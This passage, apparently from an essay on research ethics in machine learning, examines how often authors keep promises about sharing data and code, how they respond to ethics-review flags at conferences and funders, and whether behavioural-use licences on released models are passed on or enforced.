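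Another 49 authors said they would share if certain conditions were met. Counting them as having kept their promise raises the rate to 22% of those emailed. This may be fairer, because two-thirds of the cardiology statements that Archer and colleagues analysed had offered the data only under conditions. More than half of the 49 cited ethical or legal restrictions, as did ten of the 26 who refused outright. Authors who withhold medical records to keep a promise of privacy still break their promise to share, and their mistake was to promise access before checking what the patients had agreed to.

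Data-sharing rates also vary between disciplines. In *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021) studied 875 articles from *Nature* and *Science* in nine fields. They contacted 310 authors whose essential data were not already public and obtained the data in 39% of cases, with rates ranging from 28% to 56% depending on the field. Social scientists were the most likely to reply but also among the most likely to decline, while researchers in forestry and ecology were more likely to ignore the request. The most common reasons for declining were lack of time to look for the data (29%), loss of the data (28%) and privacy or legal concerns (23%).

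These authors were much more forthcoming than those Gabelica and colleagues approached. The two groups differ in too many ways to say why, but papers in *Nature* and *Science* attract more scrutiny, which would raise both *p* and *L*. The age of the paper also mattered. Tedersoo and colleagues obtained data from 56% of the authors they contacted about papers from 2010 to 2019, but from only 29% for the decade before. They estimated that the availability of data on request fell by about 6% a year. A promise with no end date therefore becomes harder to keep as files disappear and people change jobs, even if they still intend to keep it.

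In a comparison close to the difference test, Tedersoo and colleagues obtained the data in 42% of cases where authors had promised to share on request and 38% where they had made no such statement, a gap that was not statistically significant. Gabelica and colleagues also concluded that authors who had offered their data were no more likely to provide them than authors who had not. Neither comparison was randomised, and the *Nature* and *Science* sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, if the promise itself had a large effect, authors who made it should have shared their data noticeably more often.

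Some of these promises may have been reluctant from the start. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical studies, researchers can say whether they plan to share data on individual participants, but they need not answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, found that researchers said yes for only 10% of 313,990 studies. Statements about data sharing are far more common in journals that require them. Archer and colleagues found them in 96% of articles in *Circulation*, which requires them, and in 6% of those in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which had no such policy. They note that some authors feel pressure to declare their data available because they fear that their paper could be rejected if they refuse.

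*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials from before a new policy on data-sharing statements with 65 from after it. None of the earlier articles had a statement, and 11 of the later ones did. In five of those 11, the authors offered to share data on request, but Bergeat's team could not reach any of them. The team obtained usable data from two trials in each group. This small study suggests that the policy produced some promises but no detectable increase in sharing, although several of the journals had adopted a weaker version of it or none at all.

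Journals rarely find out whether authors keep their promises to share data. A paper in *PLOS Medicine*, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told*, describes monitoring of data-sharing policies as "almost non-existent" at most journals. In the model, *p* is close to zero unless another researcher asks for the data, and even then the author can ignore the request without losing anything.

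### Promised code

Releasing code should be one of the easier promises for machine-learning authors to keep, because the code already exists and readers can see at once whether it has been released. Releasing it may also benefit authors, since Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. They point out that this is only a correlation, and better or more popular work may be more likely to come with code.

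Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to look for code from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 47% of the 18,029 papers accepted in 2025 had working links to code for training or testing the model. At the four conferences held in both 2024 and 2025, the share of papers that provided training code fell from 45% to 40%.

The researchers adjusted their instructions to the model until its answers matched a human analysis of 100 papers, so the match on those papers is unsurprising. They did not measure the error on the rest, but they believe their figures are slightly too high. *Paper2Code* (2025) reports a much lower 19.5% for three of the same conferences in 2024, but it counted only links in abstracts, and many authors put the link elsewhere.

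Many authors never said they would release anything, so a low rate of release does not imply a high rate of broken promises. Links provide a better test, because an author who prints one is telling readers that the code is there. The language model found a likely code link in 3,272 ICLR 2025 papers. The researchers could not download anything from 754 of these links, and only 1,964 led to code for training or testing. Some links failed because the model had picked out somebody else's software, but other failures were real, including repositories that contained only a short description. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that it is easy to find repositories that have displayed "code coming soon" for a year or more. They add that reviewers sometimes count a promise of code in a paper's favour.

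In *Shoulders of Giants*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) used a keyword search and manual reading to find promises to release data, code or models in language-processing papers. They report that more than 30% of the papers they analysed did not publicly release what their authors had promised. Even at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference, which specialises in datasets, 36% of the papers whose authors promised data gave no link to it.

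In a sample of 430 newer papers with promises, dead ends were more common for data than for code. Ranathunga and colleagues tried each link only once and did not look for links in other versions of a paper, so they may have missed some releases. They were otherwise lenient, accepting any repository with relevant files without checking whether it was complete or whether the code ran. Their sample also gave extra weight to less widely studied languages, where missing data were more common, so the 30% may not hold for the whole field.

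Authors can also keep a promise to share code, but only briefly. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 104 papers on using AI to confirm security flaws in software and found that 59 had publicly reachable code or other materials in August 2026. Two more had passed the first check, but their links expired before the researchers tried to download the files. Both had used a service that hosts code anonymously during peer review and later takes it down. Reviewers could have seen the code and credited the authors with openness before it became unavailable.

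Some authors in security research may deliberately withhold code because attackers could use it. A survey of links would count them together with authors who forgot to release theirs. Readers can tell the difference when authors state their reason and say who can have access.

### Suggestions for future work

Most ethical commitments concern other people as well as the authors, so it also matters which statements in a paper others act on. In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) collected 72,070 suggestions for further research from 23,113 papers on language processing published between 1979 and 2025. They used citations and similarity of wording to find later papers that might have followed up each suggestion, then had a language model judge from the abstracts whether any had. About half of the suggestions had been at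 least partly taken up.

| Kind of suggestion | Number | Later taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the work to a practical task | 4,096 | 66% |
| Extend it to new data, languages or settings | 21,800 | 54% |
| Explore a new direction | 10,643 | 54% |
| Fix a limitation | 35,529 | 45% |

When somebody took up a suggestion for future work, the follow-up paper had no author in common with the original in 93% of cases. Only 5% of follow-ups clearly involved an original author, which is less than 3% of all suggestions. Some suggestions, such as "future work could test other languages", don't commit anyone to doing the work. But some authors write "we plan to", and the low figure is a reason not to rely on such plans. Boriceanu and colleagues warn that matching authors by name misses some cases, so the real share involving an original author is probably higher. The research community is also far larger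 than any one team, so others would do most of the follow-up even if every author were diligent.

The 50% estimate is uncertain. Two people checked a sample of 200 suggestions and often disagreed. One judged that 37% had been taken up, and the other 52%. Their agreement score was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Boriceanu and colleagues counted partial follow-up as success, and found that the language model too often counted papers on neighbouring topics as follow-up. When they corrected for this using the stricter person's answers, the overall estimate fell to about 37%. The 21-percentage-point gap between applications and fixes is probably more reliable than either rate, unless the model overcounted follow-up more for one kind than the other.

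A follow-up also does not show that the suggestion had any influence. A later paper could count as a follow-up without citing the earlier one, and nearly half of the follow-ups appeared within a year, when many of those projects were probably already under way. If the suggestion was an obvious next step, other researchers could have taken it without reading the earlier paper.

With that caution, the pattern is what one would expect from researchers who need to publish. A practical application can become its own paper, often with a ready-made task and dataset, while fixing someone else's limitation can be harder and earn less credit. The same pattern appeared across topics. Other researchers took up at least 59% of suggestions about transferring methods between languages and about summarising specialised texts, but only 44% of those about detecting cultural bias and 37% of those about defending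 models against attacks.

Ethical statements that give other researchers something to work on, such as a test for bias with a public dataset, therefore seem more likely to spread than warnings alone. A request not to use face recognition on crowds gives other researchers nothing to publish, and complying with it may mean giving up a project. The study did not include such restrictions, so it doesn't show how often people respect them, but they don't offer other researchers the kind of work that appears to have helped the most popular suggestions.

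## Commitments made to reviewers and funders

Reviewers and funders can withhold something researchers want, so researchers can gain by making promises to them. Suppose an ethics reviewer objects to the public release of the face-recognition model, and the researchers expect that promising to restrict access would raise their chance of acceptance from 40% to 50%. If publication is worth $20,000 to them, the promise is worth $2,000, but keeping it would cost them $5,000 because they would have to vet every applicant. (These numbers are invented.) The researchers gain by making the promise and, if nobody checks, by breaking it once the conference has decided.

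The conference can prevent this by accepting the paper only after the authors have set up the restrictions. They will probably spend the $5,000 to get a publication worth $20,000. A funder can similarly hold back a grant until the restrictions are in place. This leverage ends once the researchers have their publication or their money. It also ends if the conference rejects the paper, because the authors can submit it somewhere else.

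### Who flags a paper, and who decides

Most ethics flags come from the ordinary reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 review form, which has an optional box for flagging a paper and a list of the expertise an ethics reviewer might need, such as privacy or legal compliance. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the ethics review process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. The program committee alone decides whether to accept a paper, and when it has rejected papers on ethical grounds, it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the program chairs first confirm that a flagged concern is real, and may then bring in extra reviewers.

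Conferences rarely make acceptance conditional on ethical changes. In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 papers submitted to the main track of NeurIPS, or about 3%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specified changes, and all eight were eventually published. They rejected another because its authors could not realistically have made the changes before the final version was due. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports seven conditional acceptances that year. Most of those authors had to clarify how they had handled research on people.

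In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flags may not have caused the lower rate, because some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as badly presented results.

Whether a paper gets a flag also depends heavily on who reviews it. In 97% of the flagged papers, only one reviewer raised the concern. That year NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not arbitrary. The chairs also searched for keywords and found further cases, including papers on surveillance and papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn.

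The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they split in another 26%. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent issue. The separate datasets track had 31 confirmed cases among 81 flagged papers. Four were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

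Better forms may reduce mistaken flags. More than 112 of the main-track flags in 2022 came without explanation. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* now require reviewers to justify every flag. In 2023 NeurIPS made main-track reviewers name at least one area of concern, and the share of papers they flagged fell slightly, from 3.48% to 3.20%. The organisers took the falling rates as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The new requirement may also have discouraged reviewers with only a vague complaint from flagging papers.

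### What authors promise ethics reviewers

The exchanges between authors and ethics reviewers contain many promises. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read all 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS made public for 2021. These covered 50 papers, including every flagged paper that was accepted. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers were not public.

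The ethics reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in 64 of the 96 reviews, and removing something in only six. In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked them to take steps to reduce one. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" two concerns as long as they could explain how these affected the value of their model.

Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One team had used a dataset of small images that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The team explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had, and promised to replace it, which anyone could check in the final version. Another team agreed that its work on copying other people's models carried real dangers. It promised to discuss them, which a reader could also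 check, and to "formulate new directions towards mitigating such attacks". It is hard to say what would count as breaking that second promise.

Some authors defended their work, whether or not they also changed it. In 15 of the 56 replies they pointed to its benefits, and in 12 they limited the situations it was meant for. One team wrote that it did not want anyone to use its model in production, but this does not stop a company that has downloaded the model from doing so.

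Conferences seldom check these promises. Liu and colleagues note that NeurIPS verified recommended changes before final acceptance only for papers it had accepted conditionally. Other authors, much like those in Chen and Gurevych's audit of rebuttals, were free not to do what they had offered.

The reply rates suggest that leverage matters even before the decision. Authors replied to 58% of the public ethics reviews, most of which were for accepted papers, but to only 31% of all ethics reviews that year. They had already seen their ordinary reviews when the ethics reviews arrived, so those with poor scores had less to gain from a careful answer. Some had withdrawn their papers, which would also lower the overall reply rate.

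### What happens after a rejection

Researchers whose paper is rejected can ignore the reviewers and submit it to another conference. ICLR publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers, so outsiders can see what the researchers do next. For *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Kento Nishi and three colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498 of them. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

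Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched an index of scholarly work for later versions, using titles, authors and terms from the abstracts. They read the 601 best matches and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
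|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

"Procedures" here include consent, oversight and access to data, while "methods" include the data, models and experiments. Authors changed one or both in 76 cases (17%). Some removed information that identified people, and others added safety tests or obtained approval from an ethics board.

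The 17% does not measure compliance, because ethics reviewers often ask only for more discussion. An author who added exactly the paragraph a reviewer requested would count under "mainly wording". Authors made some relevant change in 229 of the 446 resubmissions, just over half. The 217 cases with no change are harder to excuse, unless the flag was a mistake.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length in their rebuttals and made partial concessions that were missing from the later version. The researchers do not say how many of the 25 did this. In most of these cases, only one reviewer out of three to five had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a higher score than the others did. Researchers resubmitting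 such a paper to another conference would improve their chances more by satisfying the technical critics.

The researchers invited an author from each of the 25 cases to an interview, and three replied. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics. Another rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third accepted several concerns as "fair points" and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling, but still saw peer review as "really about an editorial process". All three separated what reviewers made them publish from what they chose to study, though a sample of three volunteers cannot show how common that attitude is.

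The study probably misses some of the strongest effects of ethics flags, because authors who abandoned a project over a flag would have left no resubmission to find. The researchers confirmed no later version for 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If flags led authors to abandon even 5% of those projects, the number of substantive responses would rise from 76 to about 147. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have kept more of their promises.

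Other limits could make flags look more effective than they are. Authors often change their methods between submissions because another reviewer asked or the project has moved on. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the relevant practice predated the flag. The study had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so it cannot pass the difference test. Assembling one should be possible, since flags depend so much on which reviewer is chosen that many papers with similar problems must have gone unflagged.

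Some flags are also mistaken, and authors should not change a sound method to satisfy a mistaken reviewer. At NeurIPS in 2021, 35% of flags were judged groundless by both ethics reviewers. If the same share of the ICLR flags were groundless, about 288 of the 446 resubmissions would have had a real problem to fix. Even if all 76 substantive changes were made in those 288 papers, the share with substantive changes would rise only to 26%.

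### Grants that depend on a commitment

Funders can act before researchers have collected any data. In 2020 Stanford University began an Ethics and Society Review for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Levi and colleagues designed and ran the process, and describe it in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021).

Applicants submit their proposal with a short statement that describes the risks to society, sets out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce them, and explains how their own design applies those principles. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan. HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.

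At least two members of the panel, drawn from fields such as computer science, philosophy and medicine, read each proposal. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but applicants see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the hardest cases. It clears some projects at once and asks the other applicants to respond. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* website, the exchange takes one or two weeks, and applicants' written replies can include commitments to specific safeguards. Afterward, the panel sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

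In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All six applicants for large grants and ten of the 35 applicants for smaller "seed" grants had to respond to its comments. The panel eventually recommended every project.

The panel can turn a principle into a commitment, as it did with one seed grant. The applicants wanted to detect stress at work without attaching sensors to people's bodies, and recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. At first they said only that they would take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a written reply about protecting the data, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Anyone could check this by reading the papers. In another project, on AI tutors, the researchers committed to designing the system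 for use with a teacher in the room, so that it would support teachers rather than replace them.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 26 people from 23 projects responded. Fifteen of them (58%) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project, though five of those fifteen only "somewhat" agreed. With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%.

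In interviews with 16 of the researchers, four could name something they had changed. One had reconsidered the project's main research question to put privacy first, and another had changed how the team worked with local experts. Six said it was too early to point to a change, though they expected the review to influence the project. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel had raised problems with data collection after the data had been collected, so even a review at the grant stage can come too late.

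The review may also have worked because researchers wanted to avoid embarrassment. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want the panel to catch it overlooking obvious harms. But another engineer, who had gone through two rounds of replies, said the questions "weren't going to change our research design in any way".

These answers come from people who had just been through a review that controlled their funding. Bernstein and colleagues used interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme, which may have encouraged candour. But they had not measured participants' attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because of the ethics review. Those few might have designed their projects carefully even without the review.

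Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals for AI research worth over $67 million. The organisers had added questions about common risks to the form after the first applicants asked for more guidance. They had also struggled to get panel members to act as coaches rather than judges, and now described the feedback as coaching.

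The new form seems to have helped at least one team, which wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The form's example of a risk helped the researchers realise that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They committed to publicising its intended uses and monitoring how people used it. The panel wanted stronger safeguards, so the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help. The panel then began work on a general framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

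It is unclear whether researchers kept the promises they made to get their grants released. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for a short update with each project's annual report. Stanford HAI found bias risks in 80% of its projects' proposals and deliberate misuse risks in 61%, but gave no figures on how many safeguards researchers had put in place. The stress-detection team's promise to explain its privacy protections, for example, could be checked against its papers.

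### Comparing the two kinds of leverage

The clearest advantage of the Stanford review is that it happens earlier than conference review, where reviewers usually see a project only once it is finished. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require an early ethics submission before they accept a full paper, which would bring some of the same benefit.

It is less clear that the funder has more leverage than the conference. Both lose most of their leverage once they have paid the grant or published the paper. A funder that pays in yearly instalments can keep some, but only if it also checks what the researchers have done. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status, although that is a drastic response to a missing paragraph. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the funder's review does not threaten academic freedom because researchers who object to it can seek other funding. That option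 also limits how much the panel can demand, just as being able to submit to other conferences limits what reviewers can demand.

In the Stanford study, 58% of respondents reported an influence, while 17% of the ICLR resubmissions changed in substance. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that funders have more effect than reviewers. Stanford asked researchers for their own opinion and counted even a slight influence. The ICLR study compared documents, counted only changes to methods or procedures, and covered only papers that had failed. A closer comparison is with the Stanford interviews, in which four of 16 researchers (25%) could name a concrete change. With so few people, that is not clearly different from 17%. The ICLR study is better evidence of what researchers did because it does not depend on their word, but the Stanford study is more likely to detect changes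 made early in a project, which a comparison of two finished papers would miss.

### Should authors have to disclose earlier flags?

After a rejection, authors can currently hope that the next reviewers will not notice the ethical problem. Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors who resubmit to tell the new conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag. These authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the paper. Authors would have more reason to keep the concessions they had made, because the new conference would know about the earlier objection.

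Many researchers would worry that this could prejudice the new reviewers, and an experiment has found a similar bias. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) asked 133 inexperienced reviewers, mostly graduate students, to each review one of 19 papers. A random half read a note saying that NeurIPS had rejected the paper. They gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). A gap of that size can determine whether a borderline paper is accepted. More experienced reviewers, who were not included in the experiment, might react differently.

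Researchers take the danger of bias against resubmissions seriously. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in major machine-learning conferences. About 42% of those who ranked the effects of publishing rejected papers and their reviews put this bias first. About 28% of authors said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish them. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to seek out earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, though mainly to protect the authors' anonymity.

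The proposal largely avoids the bias that Stelmakh and colleagues measured, because ordinary reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them would not see the earlier reviews, scores or conference. EMNLP used a similar kind of confidentiality in 2019, when it let authors disclose a paper's history to senior committee members only. Disclosure would probably have to be compulsory, since a programming conference dropped its option to upload old reviews after no author used it.

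The independent ethics reviewer could still be biased. Someone who knows that a colleague has already objected may look harder for a problem, and many of the original flags will have been mistaken. Conferences could reduce this risk by sending ethics reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged papers without saying which are which. That would take more reviewers, and NeurIPS asks each of its ethics reviewers to handle no more than five papers.

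Enforcement would be harder. The next conference could look up an ICLR flag because ICLR's reviews are public, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Unless the conferences shared their records, they would have to rely on authors to report their own flags, including authors who had dropped the concessions they made to the previous reviewers.

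## Conditions attached to released models and datasets

A licence can still restrict how people use a model or dataset after a conference or funder has lost its influence, because the terms apply for as long as the model or dataset is in use. The researchers with the face-recognition model could let anyone download it, provided they don't use it to identify people in public places. The researchers would not have to vet applicants, but they would depend on strangers to read the condition, obey it and pass it on.

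### From a model to an application

One behavioural-use clause in a licence by BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, forbids people to use a model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clause.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model released under this licence, training it further on new examples so that it writes insults in the style of a stand-up comedian. The developer posts the new version on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A company builds it into a party game, and one player uses the game to send hundreds of insults to a former partner.

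The clause binds that player only if the developer released the comedian model under the same restriction and the company included it in the terms that players accept. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that licences written for AI models commonly require users to pass such restrictions on, so an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. If the developer and the company both complied, the player has broken an agreement and the company has grounds to close the account. If the developer posted the comedian model without restrictions, the company may not know about the clause.

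The wording is also open to dispute. Comedians often disparage people, so a strict reader could say that the comedian model breaks the licence even if no player misuses it.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) explains that a licence is a contract in which the owner of a right, such as a copyright, permits others to use the work within limits. Someone who exceeds those limits may have both broken the contract and infringed the owner's rights, and the owner can sue on either ground. But the owner has to discover the breach and bring the case.

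### How many authors use these clauses

Responsible AI licences spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) estimated in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that about 40,000 repositories (online project folders) had adopted them by the end of 2023. The table combines their counts for Hugging Face with the figures they published in 2025.

| Date | Models under behavioural-use licences | Share of models with any licence |
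|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

The first three rows leave out models under Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also contains behavioural-use clauses. There were 3,566 such models in January 2024. In 2025, 61.5% of models had an open-source licence, which lets people use a model for any purpose. McDuff and colleagues give both 2025 figures as shares of "models", but they must mean models with a licence, because they found licences on only about 650,000 of 1.7 million models, and 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than a million. Fewer than 5% of all the models therefore had a behavioural-use licence.

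McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, but only the number of models rose, while their share halved. One likely reason is that several popular model families, including Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, come with open-source licences, and people who fine-tune a model often keep its licence. The share also depends on how researchers classify licences. Jewitt and colleagues put 19% of licensed models in a category of machine-learning licences in April 2025.

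The image generator Stable Diffusion has a behavioural-use licence, and McDuff and colleagues found that such licences were most common among text-to-image models. Many of the 41,700 models were probably fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion whose makers kept its licence, so the counts do not represent tens of thousands of separate ethical decisions. That would still be a modest success on the heeding test, because the makers passed the clause on, even if they did so without thinking about it.

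For the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four researchers and developers who had released well-known projects under these licences. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it. One said that writing a licence was "not our expertise", and another said that users would struggle to tell one modified licence from the next. McDuff and colleagues had built an online tool that assembles a licence from standard clauses, and people used it to create 308 licences in its first 14 months.

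The licences largely agree on what to forbid. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. In 2025 they found that some licences had almost identical wording, while others shared only the general idea. For example, the terms for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models both forbid harassment, but Meta also lists threats and bullying, while Google lists content that encourages hatred.

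Users of the online tool had to accept ten clauses and could add up to 15 more. Clauses about disinformation were among the most popular, and those about uses that risk death or injury were the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people found it harder to imagine how a model that writes text could kill someone. If they are right, licences, like ethics statements, cover only the harms their authors think of.

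Conditions on datasets are patchier. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found that most of the datasets in two collections had no licence. Many image datasets consist of pictures from the internet, so their compilers may not own the pictures whose use they want to restrict.

### What happens to the clauses

Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from Hugging Face to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From records of about 1.6 million models, they selected 9,112 popular ones and searched GitHub for programs that named them. They kept only programs that loaded a model and did not just mention it in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects. They then compared the projects' licences with those of the models.

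In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424), the project's licence conflicted with the model's. About 85% of the conflicts were between a model's machine-learning licence and a project's permissive licence, which allows almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Many of the others involved models whose licences ban commercial use. Projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept that kind of licence in only 0.4% of cases.

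The 35.5% conflict rate depends on the rule that an application must include the model's terms. Jewitt and colleagues found a rate of 3.2% when they instead used the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which were designed for ordinary software and do not cover behavioural-use clauses.

Some of the conflicts may also be harmless. A project can use a model without including a copy if its code downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. The programmer has then licensed only their own code, and the model still comes from a page that displays the original terms. Jewitt and colleagues searched for model names in code, so they would count such a project the same way as one that copied the model and removed the clause.

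Checking whether a program reproduces a model's terms also doesn't show whether the program follows them. Such a check counts a recipe translator as a violation if its developer forgot to include the terms, but counts a program for harassing people as compliant if it includes them in full.

A second audit suggests that programmers drop clauses out of habit rather than because they object to them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined only permissive licences and found that 95.8% of models labelled with one did not include the licence text. Even when a model came with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Keeping it takes almost no effort, and hardly anyone could have an ethical objection to it. Programmers were much more careful with their own code, for which 74% of applications had a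 complete licence and copyright notice.

If habit is the problem, it should be fairly easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) estimated that programmers could resolve 86% of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence. A warning from GitHub when they publish a project might be enough. But this would only restore the text of the clause, which users could still ignore.

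Forbidden uses are much harder to count than missing licences. McDuff and colleagues report that tools for tracking whether users obey the clauses are "severely lacking". Software can detect a licensed model inside a program, but it cannot easily detect whether somebody is using the program to harass people. A small university team may not know how others are using its model. McDuff and colleagues suggest hidden marks in a model's output that would reveal its source, and a public forum where people could report breaches.

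### Would a court enforce a clause?

Contractor and colleagues argue for licences mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. Developers can ignore ethical guidelines, and legislators take years to regulate a technology that many of them have never worked with. A model's authors can attach a licence today and adapt it to what they know about the model. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a translation system that makes many mistakes, which is fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. A general law about one system's error rate would be hard to write, but the system's authors could easily forbid medical use in the licence.

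The argument depends on authors owning something they can license. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that they do for most AI models. People download a file of *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A training program produces these numbers, and US copyright law may not protect them because they are purely functional. If copyright does not protect the weights, people do not need a licence to copy them.

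Authors could still rely on contract law, since a person who accepts the terms before downloading a model has made an agreement. But a contract binds only the people who made it, so the terms would not bind someone who downloads a copy that the first user posted elsewhere. The authors might lose even against the first user, because some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law allows people to copy. Henderson and Lemley conclude that many responsible-use terms on openly released models are probably unenforceable.

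Their objection is weaker for source code, which people write and copyright normally protects. Researchers who publish both code and a trained model might therefore be able to enforce a clause against someone who copies the training program, but not against someone who copies only the model. Nearly half the licences created with McDuff's tool covered source code.

No court had settled the matter when Henderson and Lemley wrote. By December 2024, some companies had suspended users' accounts, but no model creator had sued for damages or asked a court to stop a forbidden use, despite many opportunities. The terms of openly released image generators almost always prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented, and many people have used the generators to make such images.

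In the closest thing to a test case, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create such images in August 2024. The city relied on a section of California's business code, and the models' creators did not bring the case. Henderson and Lemley generally prefer this approach. They want legislators to decide which uses of AI to ban, partly because companies also use their terms to block competitors and can discourage legitimate research.

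Websites that host models can act faster than courts, but they have their own rules. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how GitHub disabled one project after users reported it, citing GitHub's acceptable use policy. A well-known face-swapping project stayed online. An author could report a breach of licence to a host, but the host would decide whether the project broke the site's rules.

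A law can also make a licence term compulsory. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to build hidden labels into the content their systems generate. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a company that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the labels working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has not done so. The company must therefore enforce the term, whereas an academic author who never checks for breaches faces no penalty.

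Terms may influence some users even when it is uncertain whether a court would enforce them. A large company may choose a model without restrictions to protect its reputation and avoid a dispute, even if it would probably win in court. Someone who harasses a former partner from an anonymous account has little to fear from the courts or the press. The terms are therefore likely to work best on the users who were already least likely to cause serious harm.

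### Withdrawing a dataset

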